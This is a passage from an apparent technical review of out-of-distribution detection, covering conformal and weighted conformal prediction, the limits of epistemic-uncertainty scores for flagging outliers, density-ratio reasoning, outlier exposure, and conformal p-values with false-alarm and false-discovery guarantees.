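*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a set of plausible models. It draws models from a Bayesian posterior, computes each model's interval, discards the most extreme endpoints and keeps the range spanned by the rest. One version discards fewer endpoints where training data are scarce, which makes the interval wider there. A conformal step then moves both ends of the interval by a constant. This restores the coverage guarantee for exchangeable data, but not for outliers.

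The method also divides the interval's width into parts due to noise, disagreement between models and the conformal correction. This matters for outlier detection because total width mixes different sources of uncertainty. Suppose a familiar but noisy input has a width of 20 from noise and 1 from disagreement, while an outlier has 5 from noise and 8 from disagreement. The familiar input has the larger total width, at 21 against 13, but the outlier has the larger width from disagreement.

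### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the conformal guarantee to covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. Their method weights each error on the calibration data by w(Xᵢ), the ratio of the input's density in the target data to its density in the source data, so errors on inputs that are more common in the target data than in the source data count for more. Because the error on the new input x is unknown, the method treats it as infinite and gives it weight w(x). The interval's half-width is the (1 − α) quantile of these weighted errors.

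If the new input's weight is too large, the quantile is infinite and so is the interval. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states the exact condition: the calibration points have less than 1 − α of the total weight. For a 95% interval, this happens when

w(x) > (1/19) Σᵢ w(Xᵢ).

With 100 calibration points of weight 1, the method gives an infinite interval for any input with a weight above about 5.3, which amounts to abstaining.

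The guarantee requires the true weights and overlapping distributions, meaning that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. Without overlap, the density ratio is infinite for some inputs. In practice, developers estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives x a probability p of coming from the target, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). On the wing-section data, weighting raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with estimated ones.

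Uneven weights also reduce the amount of usable calibration data, as measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². A hundred equal weights give 100, but if one point has weight 91 and the other 99 each have weight 1, it is about 4.3. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) bounds the coverage error for a related method with capped weights. One part of the bound measures the remaining mismatch between source and target inputs, and another shrinks as the square root of the effective sample size grows.

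### Abstention as outlier detection

Weighted conformal prediction abstains by returning an infinite interval. Whether it does so depends only on the weights, not on the prediction or the calibration errors, so the method includes an outlier detector that uses w(x) as its OOD score. Lawal and colleagues tested a weighted version of conformalized quantile regression. Its abstention rate can be read as a false-alarm rate on in-distribution data and as a detection rate under hard shift.

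| Dataset | Abstention, in distribution | Abstention, hard shift | Coverage of answered inputs, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1% | 97% | 0.67 |
| Buildings | 0% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant | 0% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yachts | 31% | 100% | none answered |
| Ships | 0% | 100% | none answered |
| Jet engines | 0% | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air-quality sensor | 0% | 68% | 0.95 |

The method abstained on 85% of hard-shift inputs on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. These rates are higher than one should expect from a detector that judges inputs one at a time, because the researchers used the entire unlabelled test set to train the classifier that estimates the weights, and trained it separately for the in-distribution and shifted sets. A few outliers among many ordinary inputs would be harder to detect.

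The false alarms on yachts occurred because the effective sample size was only 19, and a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration points even with equal weights. Small samples also explain much of the abstention under soft shift, which reached 54% for buildings and 76% for yachts. Better weights would not have helped, since on the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of soft-shift inputs with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. An abstention may therefore reflect too little calibration data rather than an unusual input.

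The method's finite intervals can still miss the true outcome. On the concrete dataset, it gave finite intervals for only about eight inputs per run, and these covered 67% of the outcomes. The coverage guarantee did not apply because the source and target distributions did not overlap. But this could happen even under a valid guarantee, because every infinite interval counts as a success. A method that gives infinite intervals for 97% of inputs reaches 95% coverage even if all its finite intervals miss.

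Coverage was good on the jet engine and air-quality sensor data, but it was not guaranteed. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct for a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, and the weights do not show whether such a change has occurred.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues make the selection explicit with a method that chooses which test inputs to answer while it computes the weights. It drops inputs with little support in the calibration data. The developer sets a minimum share of test inputs to keep, so the method must keep some even if all of them are outliers.

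A developer can also add a separate OOD score to ordinary intervals. Gustafsson and colleagues based the score on the density of a network's internal features and rejected inputs that scored higher than 95% of the validation data. They trained one model on synthetic images with 50 to 150 cells and tested it on images with 1 to 200. Rejecting almost half the test images raised the coverage of 90% intervals from about 54% to 89%. They trained another model to measure hearts on scans of contracted hearts and tested it on relaxed ones. Rejecting about 29% of the test scans raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Coverage on the rejected scans must have been roughly 68%, so their intervals were only slightly less reliable than those for the accepted scans.

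Outcomes that arrive after deployment provide more direct evidence. Across methods and datasets, Lawal and colleagues found that coverage tended to fall further when prediction errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Volkov and colleagues suggest tracking the coverage of recent 90% intervals and investigating when it drops below 85%, though they did not measure the false-alarm rate. If outcomes are independent and true coverage is still 90%, the measured coverage of 100 predictions would fall below 85% about 4% of the time.

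## Does uncertainty about the answer reveal an outlier?

Mutual information, interval length and the highest class probability all describe doubt about the answer. Using them to detect outliers relies on an argument with two premises:

1. The model is uncertain about the answer when the input is an outlier.
2. The model is not uncertain when the input is in-distribution.
3. A threshold on uncertainty therefore separates outliers from in-distribution inputs.

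In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) state that detecting outliers with second-order distributions requires the plausible models to agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on outliers. A detector can still be useful despite some exceptions, depending on how common they are and whether more data or better inference would remove them. Li and colleagues argue that the exceptions have a deeper cause, because uncertainty about which label to assign is a different quantity from uncertainty about where the input came from.

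### Confident predictions on outliers

Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a photograph of an aeroplane. Training rewards only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If the aeroplane has one of those features, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence, even though it looks like neither.

In a toy version, the classifier uses only elongation to tell dogs from cats, because dogs tend to have longer muzzles. The log-odds of "dog" over "cat" are twice the elongation. A typical dog has an elongation of 1.5, which gives log-odds of 3 and a "dog" probability of 0.95. The aeroplane has an elongation of 4, which gives log-odds of 8 and a probability of 0.9997. The classifier is more confident that the aeroplane is a dog because the aeroplane is more elongated than the typical dog, and elongation is the only feature it uses.

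Li and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks. Larger models made similar errors. For networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, several common scores were close to chance at identifying images of striped textures as outliers.

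### Uncertain predictions on familiar inputs

A photograph of a cat sitting beside a dog can be ordinary training data, and a good classifier should divide its probability between the two labels. ImageNet has many such images, since its photographs often show several objects but have only one label each. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with outliers from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024). The AUROC for separating the two groups was only about 0.6.

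Classes that look alike cause the same problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe an earlier proposal to use the highest raw score instead of the highest probability. Suppose a ten-class model gives a husky raw scores of 10 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for the other eight classes. It gives an outlier 5 for one class and 0 for the rest. The highest probability is 0.50 for the husky and 0.94 for the outlier, so the husky looks more like an outlier than the outlier does. The highest raw scores, 10 and 5, rank them correctly. In the earlier work, this change raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on some large datasets but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

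Ambiguous in-distribution inputs also make other outliers harder to catch. A detector that must accept 95% of in-distribution inputs needs an uncertainty threshold high enough to accept most of the ambiguous ones, and any outlier below that threshold passes too. Li and colleagues measured this miss rate for 14 image models and three sets of outliers. It averaged 66.5% for the highest class probability and over 60% for the highest raw score, the entropy and the energy score. Even with the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the highest class probability missed 56% of ImageNet-OOD and 48% of the texture images.

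These figures all concern scores from a single network's softmax or raw outputs, so they do not show how well second-order distributions perform. In principle, a second-order distribution can handle the photograph of a cat and a dog. If every plausible model gives each label a probability of 1/2, the models do not disagree, and a detector based on mutual information accepts the image. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) measures uncertainty by disagreement for this reason. The case for second-order distributions therefore depends on whether plausible models disagree about outliers.

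### What happens as training data accumulate

Li and colleagues argue that low epistemic uncertainty does not show that an input is in-distribution. As in-distribution data grow without bound, the posterior concentrates on one model and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even for outliers.

An example from D'Angelo and Henning shows how this can happen. Suppose only two models are possible and they disagree on every input. For example, let one give "cat" a probability of 0.8 for every photograph and the other 0.2. If the models are equally likely at first, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. After ten labelled photographs, eight of them cats, the first model is 4,096 times as likely as the second, and the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits. It falls by the same amount for photographs of cats, dogs and aeroplanes, because each label is evidence about which model is right for every input.

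Li and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation for the posterior over that layer's weights, averaged the predicted class probabilities over the posterior, and scored each input by the highest average. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

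The toy classifier suggests why. Suppose its one weight has a normal posterior with mean 2, and a hundred times as much data reduces the standard deviation from 2.5 to 0.25.

| Standard deviation of the weight | Input | Average probability of "dog" | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Dog | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | Aeroplane | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | Dog | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | Aeroplane | 0.999 | 0.0004 |

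Mutual information correctly ranks the aeroplane above the dog when there is little data, but the order reverses with more data. This happens because all the weights that remain plausible give the aeroplane a probability very close to 1, where even a large change in log-odds hardly alters the prediction.

The experiment is weaker evidence about Bayesian methods in general. A last layer on fixed features has few parameters, and ordinary data determine nearly all of them, so the posterior was bound to contract. The experiment also used the averaged softmax probability as its score rather than mutual information.

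The limit argument works only if in-distribution data determine the model's predictions everywhere, an assumption Li and colleagues leave implicit. Young's hidden-bit example violates this assumption because the labels at X = 0 carry no information about the label at X = 1. A flexible enough model can therefore remain uncertain about outliers even with unlimited data.

Even when uncertainty shrinks, it may still rank outliers above familiar inputs. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups as mutual information. Larger groups had more similar averages, so mutual information on SVHN's house numbers fell towards zero. The AUROC also fell, but slowly, and part of that fall may be due to the number of groups dropping from 24 to 2, which left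 fewer to compare.

Kirsch also trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Making the networks wider reduced mutual information on both the digits and Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, yet the AUROC improved slightly. Earlier work he cites found a similar loss of uncertainty on CIFAR-10, but detection became much worse there.

Mutual information also did well on many benchmarks in the earlier comparisons. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier acknowledge the critique by Li and colleagues and add that the advantage of mutual information can depend on the kind of shift and the evaluation set-up. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) splits epistemic uncertainty into a contribution from each class. It limits its conclusions to the shifts it tested and warns that such scores are not reliable for outliers in general.

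### The prior decides what happens away from the data

Crude approximations to the posterior might explain these failures. D'Angelo and Henning tested that explanation by using exact posteriors. With suitable priors, an infinitely wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel is determined by the architecture, and for regression with Gaussian noise the posterior has an exact formula.

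With the squared exponential (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the prior variance is the same everywhere, and each training point reduces the variance only nearby. The posterior variance is then roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of training inputs, so it can be used to detect outliers if they lie where training data are sparse.

By contrast, the kernel of a network with ReLU activations, which most modern image classifiers resemble, does not depend only on the distance between two inputs, and its prior variance grows with the length of the input vector. Suppose the network has no bias terms and there is one training input, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01. The posterior standard deviation is 0.10 at that input but only 0.01 at an input pointing in the same direction with a tenth of the length. It is zero for an all-black image, whose pixel values are all zero, because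 the network always outputs zero for that image, so the detector would rank it as more familiar than the training data.

D'Angelo and Henning found that the ReLU kernel's uncertainty reflected the data poorly on a simple two-dimensional problem. They saw similar patterns in finite networks when they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but accurate. Networks with cosine activations behaved much more like the RBF kernel. Two priors over the weights that both fitted the data well gave very different uncertainty away from it.

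They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. One digit from the test set had much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. They chose these two images as extreme cases, so the result shows that such reversals occur, but not how often.

Choosing the RBF kernel for its behaviour on outliers can make the predictions worse. On data from a periodic function, a periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the periodic model's uncertainty also stayed low far outside the training range, because the model extended the pattern there. Even if the pattern does continue and the low uncertainty is justified, the inputs are still outliers, and a detector based on uncertainty about the answer will miss them.

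### Whether intervals avoid the problem

Using a set of plausible models instead of a distribution removes the weights, but the result still depends on the model class. In the example with two models, the less likely one has a relative likelihood of 1/4,096 after ten labels. A set with a threshold of α = 0.05 excludes it, so the interval for "cat" has zero length for every input, including aeroplanes. In Young's example, both values of the hidden bit fit the training data equally well, so the interval at X = 1 runs from 0 to 1 no matter how much training data there is.

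Sets based on nearby evidence need not collapse, but they miss outliers that the network places close to training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. Its features for dogs, which were absent from training, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, probably because the task did not require the network to tell them apart.

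The researchers did not test local-evidence sets on these dogs, but they tested another feature-based detector, the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, scaled by the spread of the features. Its AUROC for dogs was 0.537.

To find out how much of this error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both in-distribution images and outliers, an advantage ordinary detectors don't have. Even with the largest transformer, the classifier's error (1 minus its AUROC) in separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. A nonlinear classifier might separate the features better, so this test doesn't establish their claim that the error is irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

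A second source of error is the choice of feature directions. Using outliers to select the most useful directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants worse, so a developer who doesn't know which outliers to expect cannot know which directions to keep.

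### Density and the ratio of densities

It may seem better to ignore the answer and model the inputs directly, flagging those with a low density under the training distribution. Generative models such as normalizing flows can estimate this density. However, the probability that an input is an outlier depends on two densities. If a share π of inputs are outliers, Bayes' rule gives

P(outlier | x) / P(ID | x) = [π / (1 − π)] · [p_out(x) / p_in(x)].

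Ranking inputs by the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Ranking them by low p_in(x) is equivalent only if it produces the same order, as it does when p_out(x) is constant.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with in-distribution inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The density ratio rises with x, and ranking inputs by it gives an AUROC of 0.92. Ranking by low density gives 0.86 because it also flags inputs far below 0, where outliers are even rarer than in-distribution inputs. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below 0 would do better than the true density, because its density falls as x rises and so it ranks inputs as the ratio does.

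Density can also fail completely when outliers cluster where the in-distribution density is highest. For example, if the outliers have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the low-density score has an AUROC of 0.06, although the ratio would detect most of them.

Density also depends on how finely the model describes its inputs. Suppose half the training photographs show dogs and half show cats, with the dogs divided evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help it detect aeroplanes as outliers. Changing the units or coordinates of the inputs also changes their density, but not the ratio of two densities at the same input.

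Measuring typicality instead means checking whether an input has the properties that most samples share, which requires choosing a property. Nearly every sample of 10,000 independent standard normal values has a Euclidean length close to 100. A sample of all zeros has the highest density and a typical average, but its length is very untypical.

Li and colleagues found that a density model could detect outliers better when it fit the training data less well. They fitted normal distributions to a network's ImageNet features, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did fairly well at detecting iNaturalist images but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

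The same objection applies to the RBF kernel. Its uncertainty tracks the density of the training inputs, which is only the denominator of the ratio, even when the prior behaves as intended. Weighted conformal prediction could estimate the whole ratio because it had a batch of unlabelled target inputs. Impossibility theorems show that no detector can work for every kind of outlier without any information about p_out.

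### Training on outliers

Examples of outliers provide some information about p_out. The most direct way to use them is to add an "other" class to the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network then recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the training classes.

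Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and trains the network to give every class equal probability on sample outliers. This improved detection on most of the new-class tests by Li and colleagues. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under covariate shift, because the network gave lower confidence to anything unusual.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation and a remedy in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They prove a lower bound on the model's log loss under covariate shift, which rises as the model's predictions on new classes approach equal probabilities. The bound is informative only if covariate-shifted inputs and inputs from new classes look similar to the model. It applies to loss, not accuracy, because an unsure model can still rank the correct class first.

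Their remedy uses a Dirichlet distribution, whose spread can vary while its average prediction stays the same. They fine-tune a trained network to widen the spread on sample outliers while keeping the average prediction close to the original. They then use the spread as the OOD score and the average as the prediction. The table compares this method with ordinary training and outlier exposure. It reports accuracy on familiar classes with added noise, and the miss rate on new classes when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

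| Training classes | Method | Sample outliers | Accuracy with noise | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | None | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | Small ImageNet images | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate spread | Small ImageNet images | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Ordinary training | None | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | The other 800 classes | 74.8% | 53.6% |
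| 200 ImageNet classes | Separate spread | The other 800 classes | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the method detected outliers about as well as outlier exposure did, without reducing accuracy as outlier exposure does. On the 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure hardly reduced accuracy, and the method's detector still missed almost half the outliers even though it had trained on images from 800 other classes.

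The result shows that a second-order distribution can carry information about whether an input is in-distribution, separately from doubt about its label. The spread is informative here because the model was trained with sample outliers to make it so. The result therefore doesn't contradict the critique, which concerns models trained only on in-distribution data.

### Pretraining on broader data

Pretraining can teach a network distinctions that its final task doesn't require. A cat-dog classifier built on a network pretrained on images that included aeroplanes may still represent aeroplanes differently from dogs. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining over many classes generally helps. Among 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were mostly better at detecting outliers.

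Some of the gain comes from pretraining on the outliers. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that several of the best models were pretrained on. Those models detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than other models with nearly the same accuracy. This result is useful to a developer whose future outliers resemble the pretraining data, but it is weak evidence about outliers that are new to the network.

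Higher accuracy doesn't always bring better detection either. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) found that later versions of the models in torchvision, a widely used software library, are more accurate on in-distribution data but significantly worse at detecting outliers. It traced the drop to the way newer training recipes affect the highest raw scores, and proposed corrections during and after training.

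### Outliers that need no flag

Some researchers reply that detectors should look for likely errors instead of unfamiliar inputs, as the position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues. If a classifier correctly labels a cartoon of a cat, flagging the cartoon only deprives the user of a correct answer. On this view, detectors should measure uncertainty about the answer, and low uncertainty on an outlier is a success if the classifier labels it correctly.

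In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested outlier scores on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The outliers came from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the scores missed 95% to 96% of these pairs, no better than flagging inputs at random. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model could answer many of the pairs correctly, and a user might not want a warning about those.

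The best score also depends on the goal. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class probabilities were best for catching errors on in-distribution images. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features did better for convolutional networks.

However, redefining the task does not make uncertainty scores reliable on new classes. The cat-dog classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane, so a confident prediction of "dog" is both an undetected error and an undetected outlier.

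## Guarantees on false alarms

Developers can control the false-alarm rate even when a score misses many outliers, because false alarms involve only in-distribution inputs, which developers usually have. Conformal p-values use a calibration set of these inputs to guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate. The guarantee holds for any score and any data distribution, as long as new in-distribution inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set.

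### From a score to a p-value

Suppose a developer has an OOD score s, fixed without looking at the calibration set, and n calibration inputs X₁, …, Xₙ. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with s(Xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

A high score gives a small p-value. In the first example of outlier scores, the four in-distribution photographs scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. If they form the calibration set, an outlier that scores 0.50 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/5. An outlier that scores 0.65 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/5.

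The detector flags x when p(x) is at most a chosen threshold t. An in-distribution input then triggers a false alarm with probability at most t, for the following reasons:

1. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its score and theirs are n + 1 exchangeable numbers.
2. Without ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest.
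3. If it is the r-th highest, r − 1 calibration scores lie above it, so p(x) = r/(n + 1). Each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 has probability 1/(n + 1).
4. Exactly ⌊t(n + 1)⌋ of these values are at most t, so the probability of a false alarm is ⌊t(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), which is at most t.

The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, because the formula counts equal scores as extreme, which can only raise the p-value. The coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction intervals follows from the same ranking argument.

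The added 1 in the numerator counts the new input. Without it, any photograph that scored above all four calibration photographs would have a p-value of zero, and the detector would flag it at every threshold, even though an in-distribution photograph scores that high one time in five. Novello and colleagues print the formula with the inequality reversed, which would give outliers large p-values, but their later equations match the version above.

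With n calibration inputs, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A detector with a 5% threshold therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs to flag anything, and one with a 0.1% threshold needs at least 999. The chance that an input with a p-value of 0.01 is in-distribution depends on how common outliers are and what scores they get, so it need not be 1%.

### One guarantee for every score

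The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. With two classes, generalized Hartley and maximum mean imprecision both equal the interval length, so all three give identical p-values. The energy score and a low α₀ in an evidential network also give the same p-values as each other when they rank inputs the same way.

Mutual information and interval length can rank inputs differently and so give different p-values, but both have the same guarantee on false alarms. Generalized Hartley detected outliers better than mutual information in most of the tests by Wang and colleagues, but a developer could limit the false-alarm rate to 5% with either score. The choice between intervals and distributions therefore affects only how many outliers the detector catches.

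The guarantee sets no minimum for how many outliers the detector flags. If the score is a random number unrelated to the input, the p-values are still valid, and the detector flags 5% of in-distribution inputs and 5% of outliers. If the score is the length of a split conformal prediction interval, which is the same for every input, every p-value is 1 and the detector never raises an alarm. A cat-dog classifier that is more confident about an aeroplane than about most dogs gives the aeroplane a p-value close to 1.

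### What one calibration set delivers

The probability in the proof is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. A developer has only one calibration set, and the detector's false-alarm rate with that set may be above or below the target.

With 999 calibration inputs and a threshold of 5%, the detector flags every input that scores above the 50th highest calibration score. Its actual false-alarm rate is the share of the in-distribution population above that score. If the inputs are independent and ties have probability zero, the share of the population that scores higher than a given calibration input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is the 50th smallest of these 999 shares, so it follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 3.7%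 and 6.4%, and nearly half give a rate above 5%.

In general, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, with ℓ = ⌊t(n + 1)⌋, and its relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(nt). The rate is therefore least predictable with small calibration sets and strict thresholds. With 100 calibration inputs and a threshold of 10%, about one calibration set in 18 gives a false-alarm rate above 15%. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and measured the false-alarm rate for each set on more than 520,000 other images. The spread of the measured rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

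A developer who needs only one threshold can correct for this by raising it slightly. Flagging inputs that score above the 41st highest of the 999 calibration scores, instead of the 50th, keeps the real false-alarm rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate falls to 4.1%, but the detector misses some outliers that the lower threshold would have flagged.

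That correction fails if the developer changes the threshold after seeing the results. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) give a correction that covers all thresholds at once. They find numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability 90%, the smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on. They replace a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. For at least 90% of calibration sets, the corrected p-values meet the false-alarm limit at every threshold.

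Many choices of b are valid, and they differ in which p-values they bound tightly. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a standard bound on distribution functions (the DKW inequality) adds about 0.04 to every p-value, which is too much for the small p-values that matter for detecting outliers. The version that Bates and colleagues derive from the Simes inequality raises the smallest p-value only from 0.001 to 0.0046, and raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. It is loose for large p-values, but those rarely lead to a flag.

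Novello and colleagues apply the same correction to benchmarks, where the in-distribution test set is also a finite sample. Their "conformal AUROC" replaces each measured false-alarm rate on the ROC curve with an upper bound. They re-evaluated 18 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark with 99% confidence. For the detector that scores images by their highest class probability, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.877 to 0.866 on similar outliers and from 0.910 to 0.900 on more distant ones. Most other corrections were also between one and two percentage points. The best detectors often differ by less than that, but their ranking may still be meaningful because they all use the same test images and the correction lowers their scores by similar amounts. The bound doesn't account for chance in which outliers the benchmark contains.

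### Many inputs and few outliers

When outliers are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are outliers, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 outliers and 4,995 in-distribution inputs, so only 1.8% of its flags are correct. A person who had to review each flag would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

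The false discovery rate is the expected share of in-distribution inputs among those flagged, with that share counted as zero when the detector flags nothing. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Given m new inputs and a target α, the procedure sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs.

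With conformal p-values, this amounts to choosing a threshold T on the score. Let N be the number of calibration scores at or above T and R the number of new inputs at or above T. The procedure uses the lowest T for which

m · [(1 + N)/(n + 1)] / R ≤ α.

The fraction in square brackets estimates the false-alarm rate from the calibration set. Multiplying it by m gives a cautious estimate of the number of false alarms, and dividing that number by R estimates their share of all flags.

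Conformal p-values are not independent, because if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is of a positive kind under which Benjamini–Hochberg is known to remain valid. A shorter proof uses a quantity from *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026).

Let F be the number of false flags. The condition on T implies that the share of false flags, F/R, is at most α · [(n + 1)/m] · F/(1 + N). Suppose c of the n + 1 scores from one new in-distribution input and the n calibration inputs are at or above T. Swapping the new input's score with another of those c scores does not change T, because T is the lowest threshold that meets the condition. By exchangeability, the new input has one of the c scores with probability c/(n + 1), and in that case 1 + N equals c. Its average contribution to F/(1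 + N) is therefore c/(n + 1) · 1/c = 1/(n + 1). There are at most m in-distribution inputs, so F/(1 + N) averages at most m/(n + 1), and the expected share of false flags is at most α.

The procedure needs a large calibration set when outliers are rare. Flagging 100 of 100,000 inputs at α = 10% requires the hundredth smallest p-value to be at most 0.0001, which is possible only with at least 9,999 calibration inputs. Flagging just one requires a p-value of at most 0.000001, and therefore about a million calibration inputs.

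Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on standard outlier datasets with a target of 20%. They used a version that also estimates how many of the new inputs are in-distribution. The score came from an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. One in ten test inputs was an outlier. The table compares ordinary p-values with those corrected for the calibration set. The "unlucky" columns give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across repeated draws of the training and calibration data.

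| Dataset | False flags, average | False flags, unlucky | Detection rate | False flags, unlucky (corrected) | Detection rate (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Credit-card fraud | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 1.2% | 14.8% | 0.6% |
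| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average false discovery rate exceeds the 20% target only on the digits, by 0.2 percentage points. It is well below the target on Cover and ALOI, where the detector catches almost no outliers. The correction removes almost no detections where outliers are easy to separate, but it removes more than three-quarters of them on the digits.

### Testing a whole batch

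Fisher's combined test checks whether a batch contains any outliers at all. It adds up −2 log p over the m inputs in the batch and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Many moderately small p-values can together trigger an alarm even if none is strong evidence alone, but the test assumes the p-values are independent.

Bates and colleagues show that, with n calibration inputs, any two in-distribution inputs' contributions to the sum have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). This correlation is tiny, but each input in a batch of m is correlated with m − 1 others, so the variance of the sum grows by a factor of about 1 + m/n. When new inputs outnumber calibration inputs three to one, the variance is four times the value used in the test. At a nominal 5%, the test then raises a false alarm in 20.5% of batches. For the worst tenth of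 calibration sets, it does so in at least 71.7% of batches. For a batch of ten and 1,000 calibration inputs, the same formula gives a false alarm rate of about 5.1%, so on average the problem is serious only for large batches.

A developer can rescale the sum to allow for the extra variance, or use the corrected p-values, which are independent once the calibration set is fixed. Batch tests can be worth this extra work. On the mammography data, the isolation forest caught 18% of outliers when it tested inputs individually. When it tested batches of ten, it caught 60% of the batches that contained outliers, at a stricter target of 10%. Half the inputs in each of those batches were outliers.

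### A separate test for each class

A false-alarm rate of 5% is an average over all in-distribution inputs, and the false alarms may fall mostly on one kind of input. If rabbits make up 5% of pet photographs, a detector could flag every rabbit and no other pets and still meet the guarantee.

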